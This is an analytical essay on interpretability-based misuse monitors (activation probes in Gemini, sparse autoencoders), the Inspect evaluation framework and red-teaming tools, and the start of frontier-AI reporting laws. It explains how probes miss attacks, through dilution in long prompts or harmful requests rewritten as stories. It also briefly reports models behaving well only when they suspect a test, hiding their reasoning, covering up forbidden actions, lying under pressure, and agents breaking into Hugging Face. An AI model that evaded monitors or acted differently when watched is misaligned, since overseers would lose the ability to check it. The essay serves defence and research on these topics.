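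## From interpretability libraries to monitors in deployed models

Training a model to refuse harmful requests works most of the time, but people keep finding phrasings that get around it. Some companies therefore also run monitors, programs that check for harmful requests while people use the model. The monitors that need the least compute use the model's activations, which SHAP and LIME normally don't use.

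These monitors came out of interpretability research, but the field set out to build something more ambitious. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the field's ambitious hope as reading a neural network "the way we read a computer program". An engineer could then have found the steps that lead a chatbot to lie. The monitors that reached production mostly score how suspicious a prompt looks, without explaining why.

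### Libraries for experiments on open models

Researchers outside the large AI companies can choose from several free Python libraries for looking inside a language model. Three of the best known are:

- TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda wrote in 2022. It records a model's activations and lets the user change any of them partway through a run.
- SAELens, which Joseph Bloom started. It trains and loads sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into readable parts.
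- nnsight, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University. It can also send an experiment to large models running on shared computers that the US National Science Foundation helps to pay for.

A typical experiment uses two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher records the activations for the Colosseum at one layer and pastes them into the run about the Eiffel Tower. If the model now answers "Rome", that layer carries the information about which building the prompt names. With the library, this experiment takes a few lines of code.

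The libraries need a model's parameters, so outsiders can use them only on models whose developers publish those parameters. Most users are academics, students and independent researchers. Company researchers also release tools for them. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a new method for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. They published the code, along with a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

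### Sparse autoencoders

Activations are hard to read because a single number usually takes part in representing many concepts. Suppose a tiny model uses two numbers to represent three concepts, each with its own direction:

- sea: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- question: (−0.5, −0.87)

A statement about the French coast produces sea + French = (0.5, 0.87). The first number alone isn't enough to identify which concepts are present, because all three affect it.

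A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the concepts. It turns an activation x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

> f = ReLU(Wx + b)
> x̂ = Df + c
> loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Training adjusts the tables W and D and the constants b and c. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second, with strength λ, penalises using many features. In the example, the features (1, 1, 0) rebuild (0.5, 0.87), but so do (2, 2, 1), because the three directions cancel out. The first set of features adds up to 2 and the second to 5, so the penalty favours (1, 1, 0), the right answer. Real autoencoders have thousands or millions of features, and nobody gives them the concepts in advance. A person or another model works out what each feature means from the texts that activate it.

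Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this method. The team hoped to put any activation into readable form, which would have made many other problems easier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they made significant tactical errors. They had measured progress by how well an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

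The team then tried a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. It expected classifiers built on readable features to handle unfamiliar requests better. It published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. An ordinary linear probe, trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect even on kinds of request missing from its training data. A probe limited to a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar requests, but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

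The researchers also gave an ordinary probe the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, and it too did worse on unfamiliar requests. The autoencoder had apparently thrown away some information the task needed. Results on making a model forget dangerous knowledge were also poor, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

Anthropic found a different use for sparse autoencoders. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Researchers start from a conversation in which a model did something worrying and look for features that were active, such as one for distress or for suspecting a test. This requires less accuracy than a classifier that has to be right about millions of prompts, because the researchers only need a lead to follow up.

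The tool is awkward even here because it produces features for every token, so a short conversation can yield thousands or even millions of them, many about grammar. Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over each whole turn. In one test, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the answer is 88. The per-token features that responded most were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged features included wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the averaged features to be the fuller description 77% of the time. However, they picked out the right turn from ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the per-token features.

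### How a probe works

The linear probe that did better than the autoencoders is much simpler. It has one weight for each number in the activation. For each token it multiplies the numbers by their weights and adds up the results, and then it averages over the prompt. With n tokens, activations x₁ to xₙ and weights w, the probe calculates

> s = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b
> flag the prompt if σ(s) > τ

Here σ maps the score to a number between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0 and τ = 0.5. A token with activation (3, 1) scores 5 and looks harmful, while one with activation (0, 1) scores −1 and looks harmless. A prompt with ten of each token has an average score of 2, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88 is above τ, so the probe flags the prompt.

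Training the probe means finding weights that separate labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used only 3,175 training examples. The paper deals with requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from legitimate questions. For example, a student may ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, or a programmer may ask a chatbot to find the weak points in their own code.

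### What went wrong with long prompts

When the same ten harmful tokens are hidden among 990 harmless ones, the average in the example drops from 2 to −0.94, and the probe lets the prompt through. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the long prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens on average, mostly computer code, and the averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in them.

An attention probe is more selective because it learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. But if it gives each of ten harmful tokens 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, those ten tokens have about half the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 0.1% in one of 900,000. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

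Training on long prompts worked, but the activations no longer fitted into the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues looked for designs that could train on short prompts and still work on long ones. One, called MultiMax, uses the highest token score instead of an average, so harmless text cannot dilute the score. It missed almost no long attacks. But one of 900,000 harmless tokens may well score high by chance, and different versions of MultiMax flagged between 7% and 82% of long harmless prompts.

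The design they selected for further tests is a compromise that calculates a weighted average for each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. A single odd token is usually not enough to trigger it, and ten harmful tokens in a row stand out however long the prompt is.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 designs. It found the MultiMax idea independently, and its final design did about as well overall as the one the researchers chose.

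| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (average) | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
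| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The last row shows a language model that reads each prompt and gives a verdict. The paper's opening figure presents the probes as better than language models, but Flash has the lowest overall error in the main table, 2.04% against 2.64% for the selected probe. The margins of error are wide, so it is fair to call the probe about as good as Flash.

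### The cost of checking a million prompts

The probe needs much less computation than a language model used as a monitor, because it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed to answer the prompt. If each activation is a list of 4,000 numbers and the probe's first layer has 100 neurons, the probe needs about 400,000 multiplications per token. A language model with ten billion parameters needs about ten billion, or 25,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues put the actual difference at more than 10,000 times.

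They also combined the two classifiers in a cascade. The probe lets through prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes the rest to the language model. The cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone, probably because they make different mistakes. For instance, the selected probe was better at detecting known jailbreaks, while Flash was better at detecting attacks disguised as stories.

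Suppose a check by Flash costs a tenth of a cent. (That price is made up, but the ratios come from the paper.) A million prompts would then cost:

| Method | Prompts that Flash reads | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Probe alone | 0 | Under $0.10 |
| Cascade passing on 8% | 80,000 | About $80 |
| Cascade passing on 3% | 30,000 | About $30 |

The paper gives both percentages for what seems to be the same cascade. Elsewhere it says the cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash, which would be $20. The uncertain prompts may be shorter than average. By any of these figures, the cascade saves more than 90%.

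False alarms are the larger problem. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts. If a service received a million such prompts and 100 attacks, the probe would flag 7,000 of the ordinary prompts and about 91 of the attacks, so only one flag in 78 would be correct. Coverity's customers stopped reading its reports when 30% were false. To limit false alarms, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A service that blocked 7,000 ordinary prompts to stop 91 attacks would soon face pressure to turn the monitor off.

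### Attackers who adapt

The right-hand column of the earlier table shows the selected probe's main weakness, which is that it missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack, and another model checked that Gemini's answer was still harmful. An attacker could do the same rewriting in a few minutes with a language model, without knowing anything about the probe.

Persistence also helped attackers. The researchers let an attacking model learn from its failures over ten turns, but repeating the first attempt worked better. They concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, and cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. But a failed attempt can leave a flag on the attacker's account, so a company that counts flags may stop an attacker before an attempt succeeds. The probes in the paper also check only prompts.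 A monitor that checks the answers might catch an attack whose wording looked harmless.

Google nevertheless put probes into the public versions of Gemini, drawing on these findings. The paper thanks fifteen people in a separate group, Gemini Introspection, for adding them. The paper's error rates all come from test data, so they don't show how well the deployed probes perform.

### Where the demand came from

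Nobody was buying activation monitors in 2024, and the demand for them came largely from AI companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's levels covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards for that level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That summer, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could help with some stages of an attack using such weapons.

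A policy like this is a mandate, although the company bound by it can also rewrite it. Much like DO-178C for aircraft software, it specifies a result and leaves the method open. A company can comply by using a second language model to read everything, but Kramár and colleagues estimate that a monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost of running the service. The policies created demand for monitors, and probes were attractive because the alternatives cost more.

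Under these policies, companies also pay for attempts to break the monitors. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who try for a reward. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the reward programs it had run between April and September, and in October declared the goal met, almost three months early. The company both set the target and judged the result, the usual weakness of an internal mandate.

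### Two changes of direction

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks. They said that AI had advanced quickly, so there were now real problems to study in current models, and that the grand goals still looked far out of reach after years of work. Nanda had already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

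Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that corresponded to suspecting a test, and subtracting it while the model ran raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. The team didn't need to understand the whole model to do this, and without it the test result would have been badly misleading.

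Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He argues that other ways of monitoring models may be getting weaker. Engineers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less revealing than a predecessor's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

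*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that describes a language model's activations in ordinary text. The method trains two copies of the model together. One describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions. Auditors used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

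However, nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. Lindsey acknowledges that monitoring a model through its activations is not yet reliable enough as a main line of defence, though it can already help find problems that reading the model's output may miss. He also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

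### Does usefulness crowd out understanding?

A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that asking how research will be useful leads people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, especially before developing them. The commenter also felt that many AI safety researchers had settled for small reductions in risk and forgotten the goal of really understanding intelligence.

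Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could add up to a large reduction in risk. One pointed out that curiosity isn't a reliable guide to what is safe, because it had also driven the development of AI.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a narrower argument that is harder to dismiss. Interpretability methods take extra effort, but under the pragmatic approach they compete on the same tasks as methods that ignore the inside of the model. Work that improves understanding without outperforming those methods doesn't survive. The essay considers natural language autoencoders a failure on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the describing model may describe thoughts that the other model never had.

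The history of probes partly supports the critics. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who wanted to know what information each layer of a network contains. Probes took about ten years to become a misuse monitor in Gemini. A manager in 2016 who required a practical use within 18 months would probably have rejected the research.

But without practical tests, researchers can spend months improving the wrong measure. DeepMind's researchers did this with sparse autoencoders before they learned that a much simpler method did better at a task they cared about. Testing methods on real tasks can reveal such mistakes early, and it need not replace basic research. Neither company has stopped basic work altogether. Nanda and colleagues say that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue somewhere, and in August 2026 Turner and colleagues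 at Anthropic were still studying a single-layer model to find out which of its connections matter. The more serious worry is that two of the field's leading teams shifted toward practical work within a year of each other, which leaves fewer people to do the basic research that might prove useful in 2036.

### Verdict

| Tool | Engineers who did not build it run it | It runs by default | Its result can change a decision | Someone pays for upkeep | Verdict |
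|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries | Only in research | No | Only in research | Grants and volunteers, for research | Stalled |
| Sparse autoencoders | Mainly interpretability researchers | No, investigators choose them | Yes, findings can inform an audit before release | Yes, Anthropic | Partly crossed |
| Probes in Gemini | Yes, a separate group added them | Yes, in user-facing versions | Yes, a high score can stop an answer | Yes, Google | Crossed |

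The interpretability libraries were built for research, where they have made thousands of experiments easier, and they have not moved beyond it. Google could not have put them straight into production because Gemini runs on the company's own processors and software. The expertise behind them did carry over, as Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, advised the Gemini probe project throughout.

The probes need continued work to stay in use. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so Google has to collect activations and train again whenever it replaces Gemini, and by then attackers will have had time to practise on the old version. As long as the company's policy calls for a monitor, Google has a reason to keep retraining the probes, because this costs much less than using a second language model.

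## Inspect and the shared evaluation frameworks

The probes in Gemini check prompts while people use the model. Before a release, a company also needs to find out what the model can do, such as break into a computer, and how often it lies. An evaluation framework lets organisations share the code for such tests instead of each writing its own. Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote for its own tests and then made freely available, has become a common choice among organisations that test models for dangerous abilities.

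### A hacking test in twenty lines

The framework's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, includes a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden on a Linux computer. The test takes about twenty lines of Python, because Inspect supplies most of the parts:

- Dataset: a list of challenges, each with instructions for the model and the correct flag.
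- Solver: the procedure that produces an answer. Here the model reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats this until it submits a flag. It gets up to three attempts.
- Sandbox: an isolated environment in which the model's commands run, so that they can't damage anything outside it.
- Scorer: a rule that marks a submission as correct if it contains the flag.
- Log: a record of the messages, commands and scores, which testers can read in a browser.

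Suppose the flag is in a compressed file. The model lists the files, unpacks the right one, reads the flag and submits it, and the scorer marks it correct. If somebody forgot to install the unpacking program, a capable model may fail. Someone who saw only the score might think the model can't hack, but they could find the real cause in the log. The scorer would also wrongly pass a model that pasted in the contents of every file on the machine without recognising the flag.

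### Why two frameworks give different scores

A benchmark is mainly a list of questions and answers, and each framework adds its own way of asking and marking. Suppose a benchmark asks how many moons Mars has, with "2" as the correct answer, and a model replies four times in different words:

| Reply | Must equal "2" | Must contain "2" | Another model judges the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | Right | Right |
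| Two | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Mars has 2 moons | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 12 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The model scores 25% with the first scorer and 75% with each of the others, though those two mark half of the replies differently. When Inspect uses a model as the judge, the model under test marks its own answers unless the tester chooses another judge, so a comparison of two models may involve two different judges.

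An agent's measured performance also depends on how many attempts and how much computing it is allowed. A model that finds the flag in 40% of attempts would find it at least once in three independent attempts 78% of the time, since 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. The UK AI Security Institute has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes how capable it appears.

Published results contain similar differences. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 60% on a virology test through the developer interface. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives 55% for Grok 4 on the same test. The gap may be because the first score covers only questions without images, a restriction the second card doesn't mention.

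Results changed more on MASK, a test of how often models lie under pressure. Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases. Four months later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.9% for Grok 4.6, but xAI had stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. The newer models may be more honest, but these figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the change in scoring.

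Even people who try to copy a test exactly have trouble matching its results. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe their work on Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. Volunteers write their own version of a published test and investigate if their result differs from the original by more than 5%. This happens fairly often, because researchers don't always publish settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

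To save money, the volunteers often use only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 will pay for. With 100 questions and a true score of 70%, chance alone can move the result by nine points in either direction. The 5% check can therefore reject a faithful copy or accept a faulty one.

A framework's logs help with this problem because they let testers compare two models question by question. If d is the difference between their scores on a question, s is the standard deviation of d, and N is the number of questions, then the average difference has a standard error of

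> SE = s / √N

Suppose model A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 670. Treated as separate samples, the results give a 95% confidence interval for A's lead of −1 to 7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. But if A alone is right on 50 questions and B alone on 20, comparing them question by question gives a standard error of 0.83 points and an interval of 1.4 to 4.6, so A is probably better. This second interval can't be calculated from a leaderboard that publishes only the averages.

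### The frameworks that came first

EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online volunteer collective, started its lm-evaluation-harness in 2020. The harness let researchers run many academic benchmarks through one program. In 2023 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used it for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights.

Using the same code for every model made the ranking more consistent but didn't establish which code was right. Users soon noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on one popular benchmark than Meta's own paper had reported. The evaluation programs had formatted the questions and extracted the answers differently.

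OpenAI released its own framework, OpenAI Evals, alongside GPT-4 in March 2023 and invited outsiders to contribute tests. Both frameworks suited questions with short answers. Safety testers increasingly wanted to watch a model use a computer over many steps, which required sandboxes and detailed logs.

### Apollo's three-month trial

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect in May 2024. Its MIT licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the software, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. The lead developer, J.J. Allaire, had previously worked on RStudio and Quarto, two popular open-source programs. In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024) presented Inspect as a way to encourage collaboration on safety testing, particularly in the public sector.

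Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, already had its own framework and had run tens of thousands of test samples with it. It tried Inspect for three months before deciding to switch. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives an unusually frank account of the arguments against:

| Worry before the trial | View after the trial |
|---|---|
| Less control over the design. Apollo's framework put more emphasis on type safety, which catches mix-ups between kinds of data | The developers took disagreements seriously, and the two teams were discussing improvements |
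| A general tool might be more complicated than one built for Apollo's needs | Apollo ran into various problems, but none that it considered fundamental |
| New features would take longer to arrive | The developers added many features the morning after Apollo asked |
| Moving the old tests could take weeks and introduce bugs | The effort should pay for itself |

Apollo saw switching to Inspect as a way to stop duplicating other people's work and to share tests more easily. In earlier collaborations, it had found converting tests to a partner's framework painful. These benefits grow with the number of users, and Inspect was already the default for many independent researchers. Inspect also had features that Apollo's framework lacked, such as tools for browsing the web.

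The UK AI Security Institute's later *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* attributes the switch to secure sandboxes and interpretability tools, which would have taken Apollo months to build. Apollo had described these features slightly differently, writing that it *expected* Inspect to add them. It switched partly because it was confident in the developers and believed they would maintain the software for at least a few years.

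Rogers's attributes fit this case well. Apollo could try Inspect on real work before abandoning its own framework, and sharing tests was an immediate benefit.

### METR and the growth of the collection

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, is giving up a larger investment, a web application called Vivaria that it built for running agents and examining their behaviour. METR's *Vivaria* now recommends Inspect for new projects and says that METR is moving to Inspect and winding down work on new Vivaria features.

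METR still needed a way to run tests on many machines at once, so it built Hawk on top of Inspect. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, Inspect provides the solvers, scorers and sandboxes, while Hawk sets up isolated environments in Amazon's cloud, manages the passwords for AI models and stores the results. Being able to build a good deal around Inspect seems to have made the move easier for METR, which Rogers would have predicted but Redwine and Riddle would not.

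More than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect by June 2026. One of them, who had a grant through the funding site Manifund, planned to work on it for two months but stayed for seven, and made 56 accepted changes to Inspect and its companion projects. The collection of ready-made tests grew from more than 70 in July 2025 to more than 120 by May 2026. AISI's figure of over 200 probably counts separate tasks, since one test can contain several.

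On 18 June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to everything a testing organisation needs around the framework. It has five parts:

- Evaluate: write tests that other people can repeat.
- Isolate: match the containment to the danger of the test.
- Connect: control and record the calls to AI companies' models.
- Run: give researchers machines, data and computing.
- Scale: run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

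The July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face showed how much weak isolation can cost.

### What the AI companies have confirmed

It is harder to establish which leading AI companies use Inspect themselves. The clearest statement comes from xAI, whose 2025 model card for Grok 4 reports using Inspect to run CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, of which the model solved 43%. The company added special filters for biological and chemical weapons, but decided that its basic refusal policy was enough for hacking because, it said, AI models were still weaker at hacking than human professionals. It based this comparison on findings from outside testers, not on the CyBench score.

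xAI's later cards don't confirm that it continued. The Grok 4.20 card gives a CyBench score without naming a framework. The Grok 4.6 card names at least eight harnesses, including xAI's own Grok Build and several belonging to companies that ran the tests for it. Some of these are agents that operate the computer during a test, and Inspect can run outside agents, so xAI may still be using it underneath. But the variety shows that the industry as a whole hasn't settled on one framework.

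Anthropic and xAI have probably both run some Inspect code, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations to look for bad behaviour, runs on Inspect in its public version. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to IT Brief New Zealand. xAI built an internal tool from Petri to test Grok 4.20. The versions used inside each company may differ from the public one.

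Other evidence that companies use Inspect is weaker. Inspect Evals includes ten tasks that Google DeepMind designed to test whether a model could spread by itself, but Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* credits the Inspect version to three contributors. Including the tasks doesn't show that DeepMind uses Inspect. Lists of corporate users on other websites don't prove that a company uses it either, unless they link to a statement from the company.

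### garak, PyRIT and the choice of threat

Red teams, who try to provoke bad behaviour, have tools of their own. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 resources for AI red teaming and related testing. Eighteen could test a model directly, and the other five helped people with steps such as writing prompts. Three of the tools show how much the designs differ:

| Tool | How it works | Main limitation |
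|---|---|---|
| garak, from NVIDIA | Sends a large set of prepared attacks and counts the successes | Someone has to add new attacks as people invent them |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Uses one AI system to attack another | The attacking model may lack a person's creativity |
| Inspect | Provides parts from which testers build their own test | Testers need to write code and supply the questions |

CSET compares the choice of tool to a bank testing its security. Lockpicks can help test whether a burglar could get in, but not whether a con artist could persuade an employee to open the vault. Similarly, garak concentrates on prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, so a good result is weak evidence about whether an agent with access to a company's servers might destroy something by accident.

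More than half of the tools that run tests use an AI model to mark the answers, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the marking is. None provided a clear way for people to do the marking instead. Many also lacked an active developer, which is a serious problem for a tool with a fixed set of attacks, because AI companies can train their models to resist the old attacks while the tool goes on reporting good results. CSET studied how the tools work rather than who uses them, so its survey can't show whether garak or PyRIT has become routine anywhere.

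### A government team as shield

AISI gave Inspect a form of protection known in niche theory as shielding. Public money paid the developers' salaries, so they did not have to sell licences or show a profit and could give the framework away. This mattered because a shared format is worth little until many people use it. A startup might have kept the best features for paying customers.

Inspect's developers also had users inside their own organization. AISI runs many of its own tests on Inspect, and its engineers built a sandboxing toolkit because existing tools didn't meet their needs. RATP had the same advantage with the B method, as did OpenAI with human feedback.

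AI companies may also have been more willing to test their models with a government institute's framework than with a competitor's. Anthropic seems to have recognized that this reluctance could be a problem for Petri, and handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the aim was to keep Petri independent of any one AI company.

The team responded quickly to Apollo, so there is little sign here of the laziness that Boon and Bakker warned long protection can cause. A more likely danger is that everyone comes to depend on the same code. Abbas and colleagues point out that an error in a shared test can spread to all the research that uses it. With separate frameworks, two organisations that got different results would at least have had a reason to look for the mistake.

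### When the money shrank

Public support for Inspect Evals has already fallen short. Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, maintained the collection under contract to AISI from January 2025. Its users included AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which based its version of CyBench on the one in Inspect Evals.

For September to November 2025, Arcadia Impact asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from one and a half. It got funding for 1.2, because AISI's budget was tight and the contract now had to cover value added tax. Arcadia estimated that it needed 68 hours of engineers' time to meet its targets for answering users, but would have fewer than 45. If it had to cut engineers' hours, reviews of new code and most bug fixes would almost stop.

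Tests need this attention even if nobody changes them. An update to a Hugging Face library stopped some of them from running. Users also reported tests that kept running with faulty tools, which is worse because they still produce a score.

Arcadia raised $50,000 from individual grant-makers to cover the gap. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, contributed $10,000, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind contributed $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over. The amounts were tiny compared with what AI companies spend on a single model, but no company that benefited from the collection had contributed.

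Since 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals has taken no new test code. People who write a test now keep it in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. The collection's *About the Register* explains that maintaining more than 120 tests in one package had become unsustainable. Updating one test can no longer break another, and contributors don't have to wait for a long review.

But the register no longer requires tests to pass most quality checks, and authors are responsible for maintaining their own tests. Arcadia had described the collection as an alternative to unmaintained research code scattered across individual repositories. The register makes such code easier to find and run, but bugs may go unfixed if a test's author has moved to another job.

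By late 2026 several organisations shared the maintenance:

| Part | What it does | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs and scores tests | AISI and Meridian Labs |
| Inspect Evals | Holds the older tests and the register of new ones | Generality Labs, a London non-profit |
| Newly registered tests | Test particular abilities or behaviour | Their authors |
| Scout and Viz | Analyse transcripts and display results | Meridian Labs |
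| Hawk | Runs Inspect on many cloud machines | METR |

Allaire has moved too, and is now a founder at Meridian Labs. Development is still fast, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists version 0.3.287 as released on 31 October 2026. If AISI withdrew, Inspect would probably survive, because its licence lets anyone continue the work and METR has built its own platform on Inspect. The quick answers and overnight features that won Apollo over would be harder to replace, because they depended on a few skilled people whose salaries didn't come from customers. PyPI, the site from which programmers install Python packages, lists Inspect and nine related packages under a single account, though other people may also have access to them.

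The organisations that rely on Inspect could become a stable source of funding, especially if legal requirements to test models increase their number. So far they have mostly contributed code.

### Verdict

| Tool | Engineers who did not build it run it | It runs by default | Its result can change a decision | Someone pays for upkeep | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect at Apollo and METR | Yes | Yes, Apollo builds all new tests on it and METR is moving its testing to it | Yes, developers can act on findings before a release | Yes, AISI and Meridian Labs | Crossed |
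| Inspect at xAI | Yes, in 2025 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed, since xAI cited outside tests when it explained its safeguards against hacking | Yes, the same | Partly crossed |
| Inspect Evals | Yes, at AISI and CAISI | No, testers choose which tests to run | Yes, it can reveal a mistake in another test | Only in part, since authors maintain new tests | Partly crossed |

Inspect took about two years to go from public release to routine use at organisations such as METR, which is very fast by Redwine and Riddle's standards. The profession it serves is small, and EleutherAI had worked out the basic idea four years earlier. Inspect's developers could also talk directly to many of the people who would decide whether to adopt it, which would have been impossible with a tool meant for all programmers.

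## Laws that require frontier developers to test and report

An evaluation framework such as Inspect can show that a new model is good at hacking, but outsiders find out only if the company tells them. Until 2025, AI companies largely chose what to publish. The European Union and California now require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to assess severe risks and explain how they do it. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

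### Model cards before the laws

In 2019 researchers proposed that every trained model come with a model card, a short document explaining what the model is for, how well it performs and where it is likely to fail. The largest companies now publish longer versions, often called system cards, which also describe safety tests and safeguards.

The practice spread slowly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who develop AI in companies. In studies from before about 2022, teams often kept no records of this kind, because few people saw the point and their employers gave them no incentive. More recent studies describe wider use of model cards and system cards, and some employees' performance targets now include good documentation.

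A card can exist and still leave out what a reader needs. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, surveyed 86 developers who build products on models that others trained. Poor documentation tied with a shortage of staff as the worst of eleven obstacles to dealing with safety, scoring 4.26 out of 5. But among eight safety practices, the developers' own record of keeping clear documentation ranked second to last, at 2.93 out of 4. These ratings measure frustration and habits and don't show how complete the cards are.

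California's *SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but finds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

### The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how a company can do this. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A company may comply with the Act in other ways.

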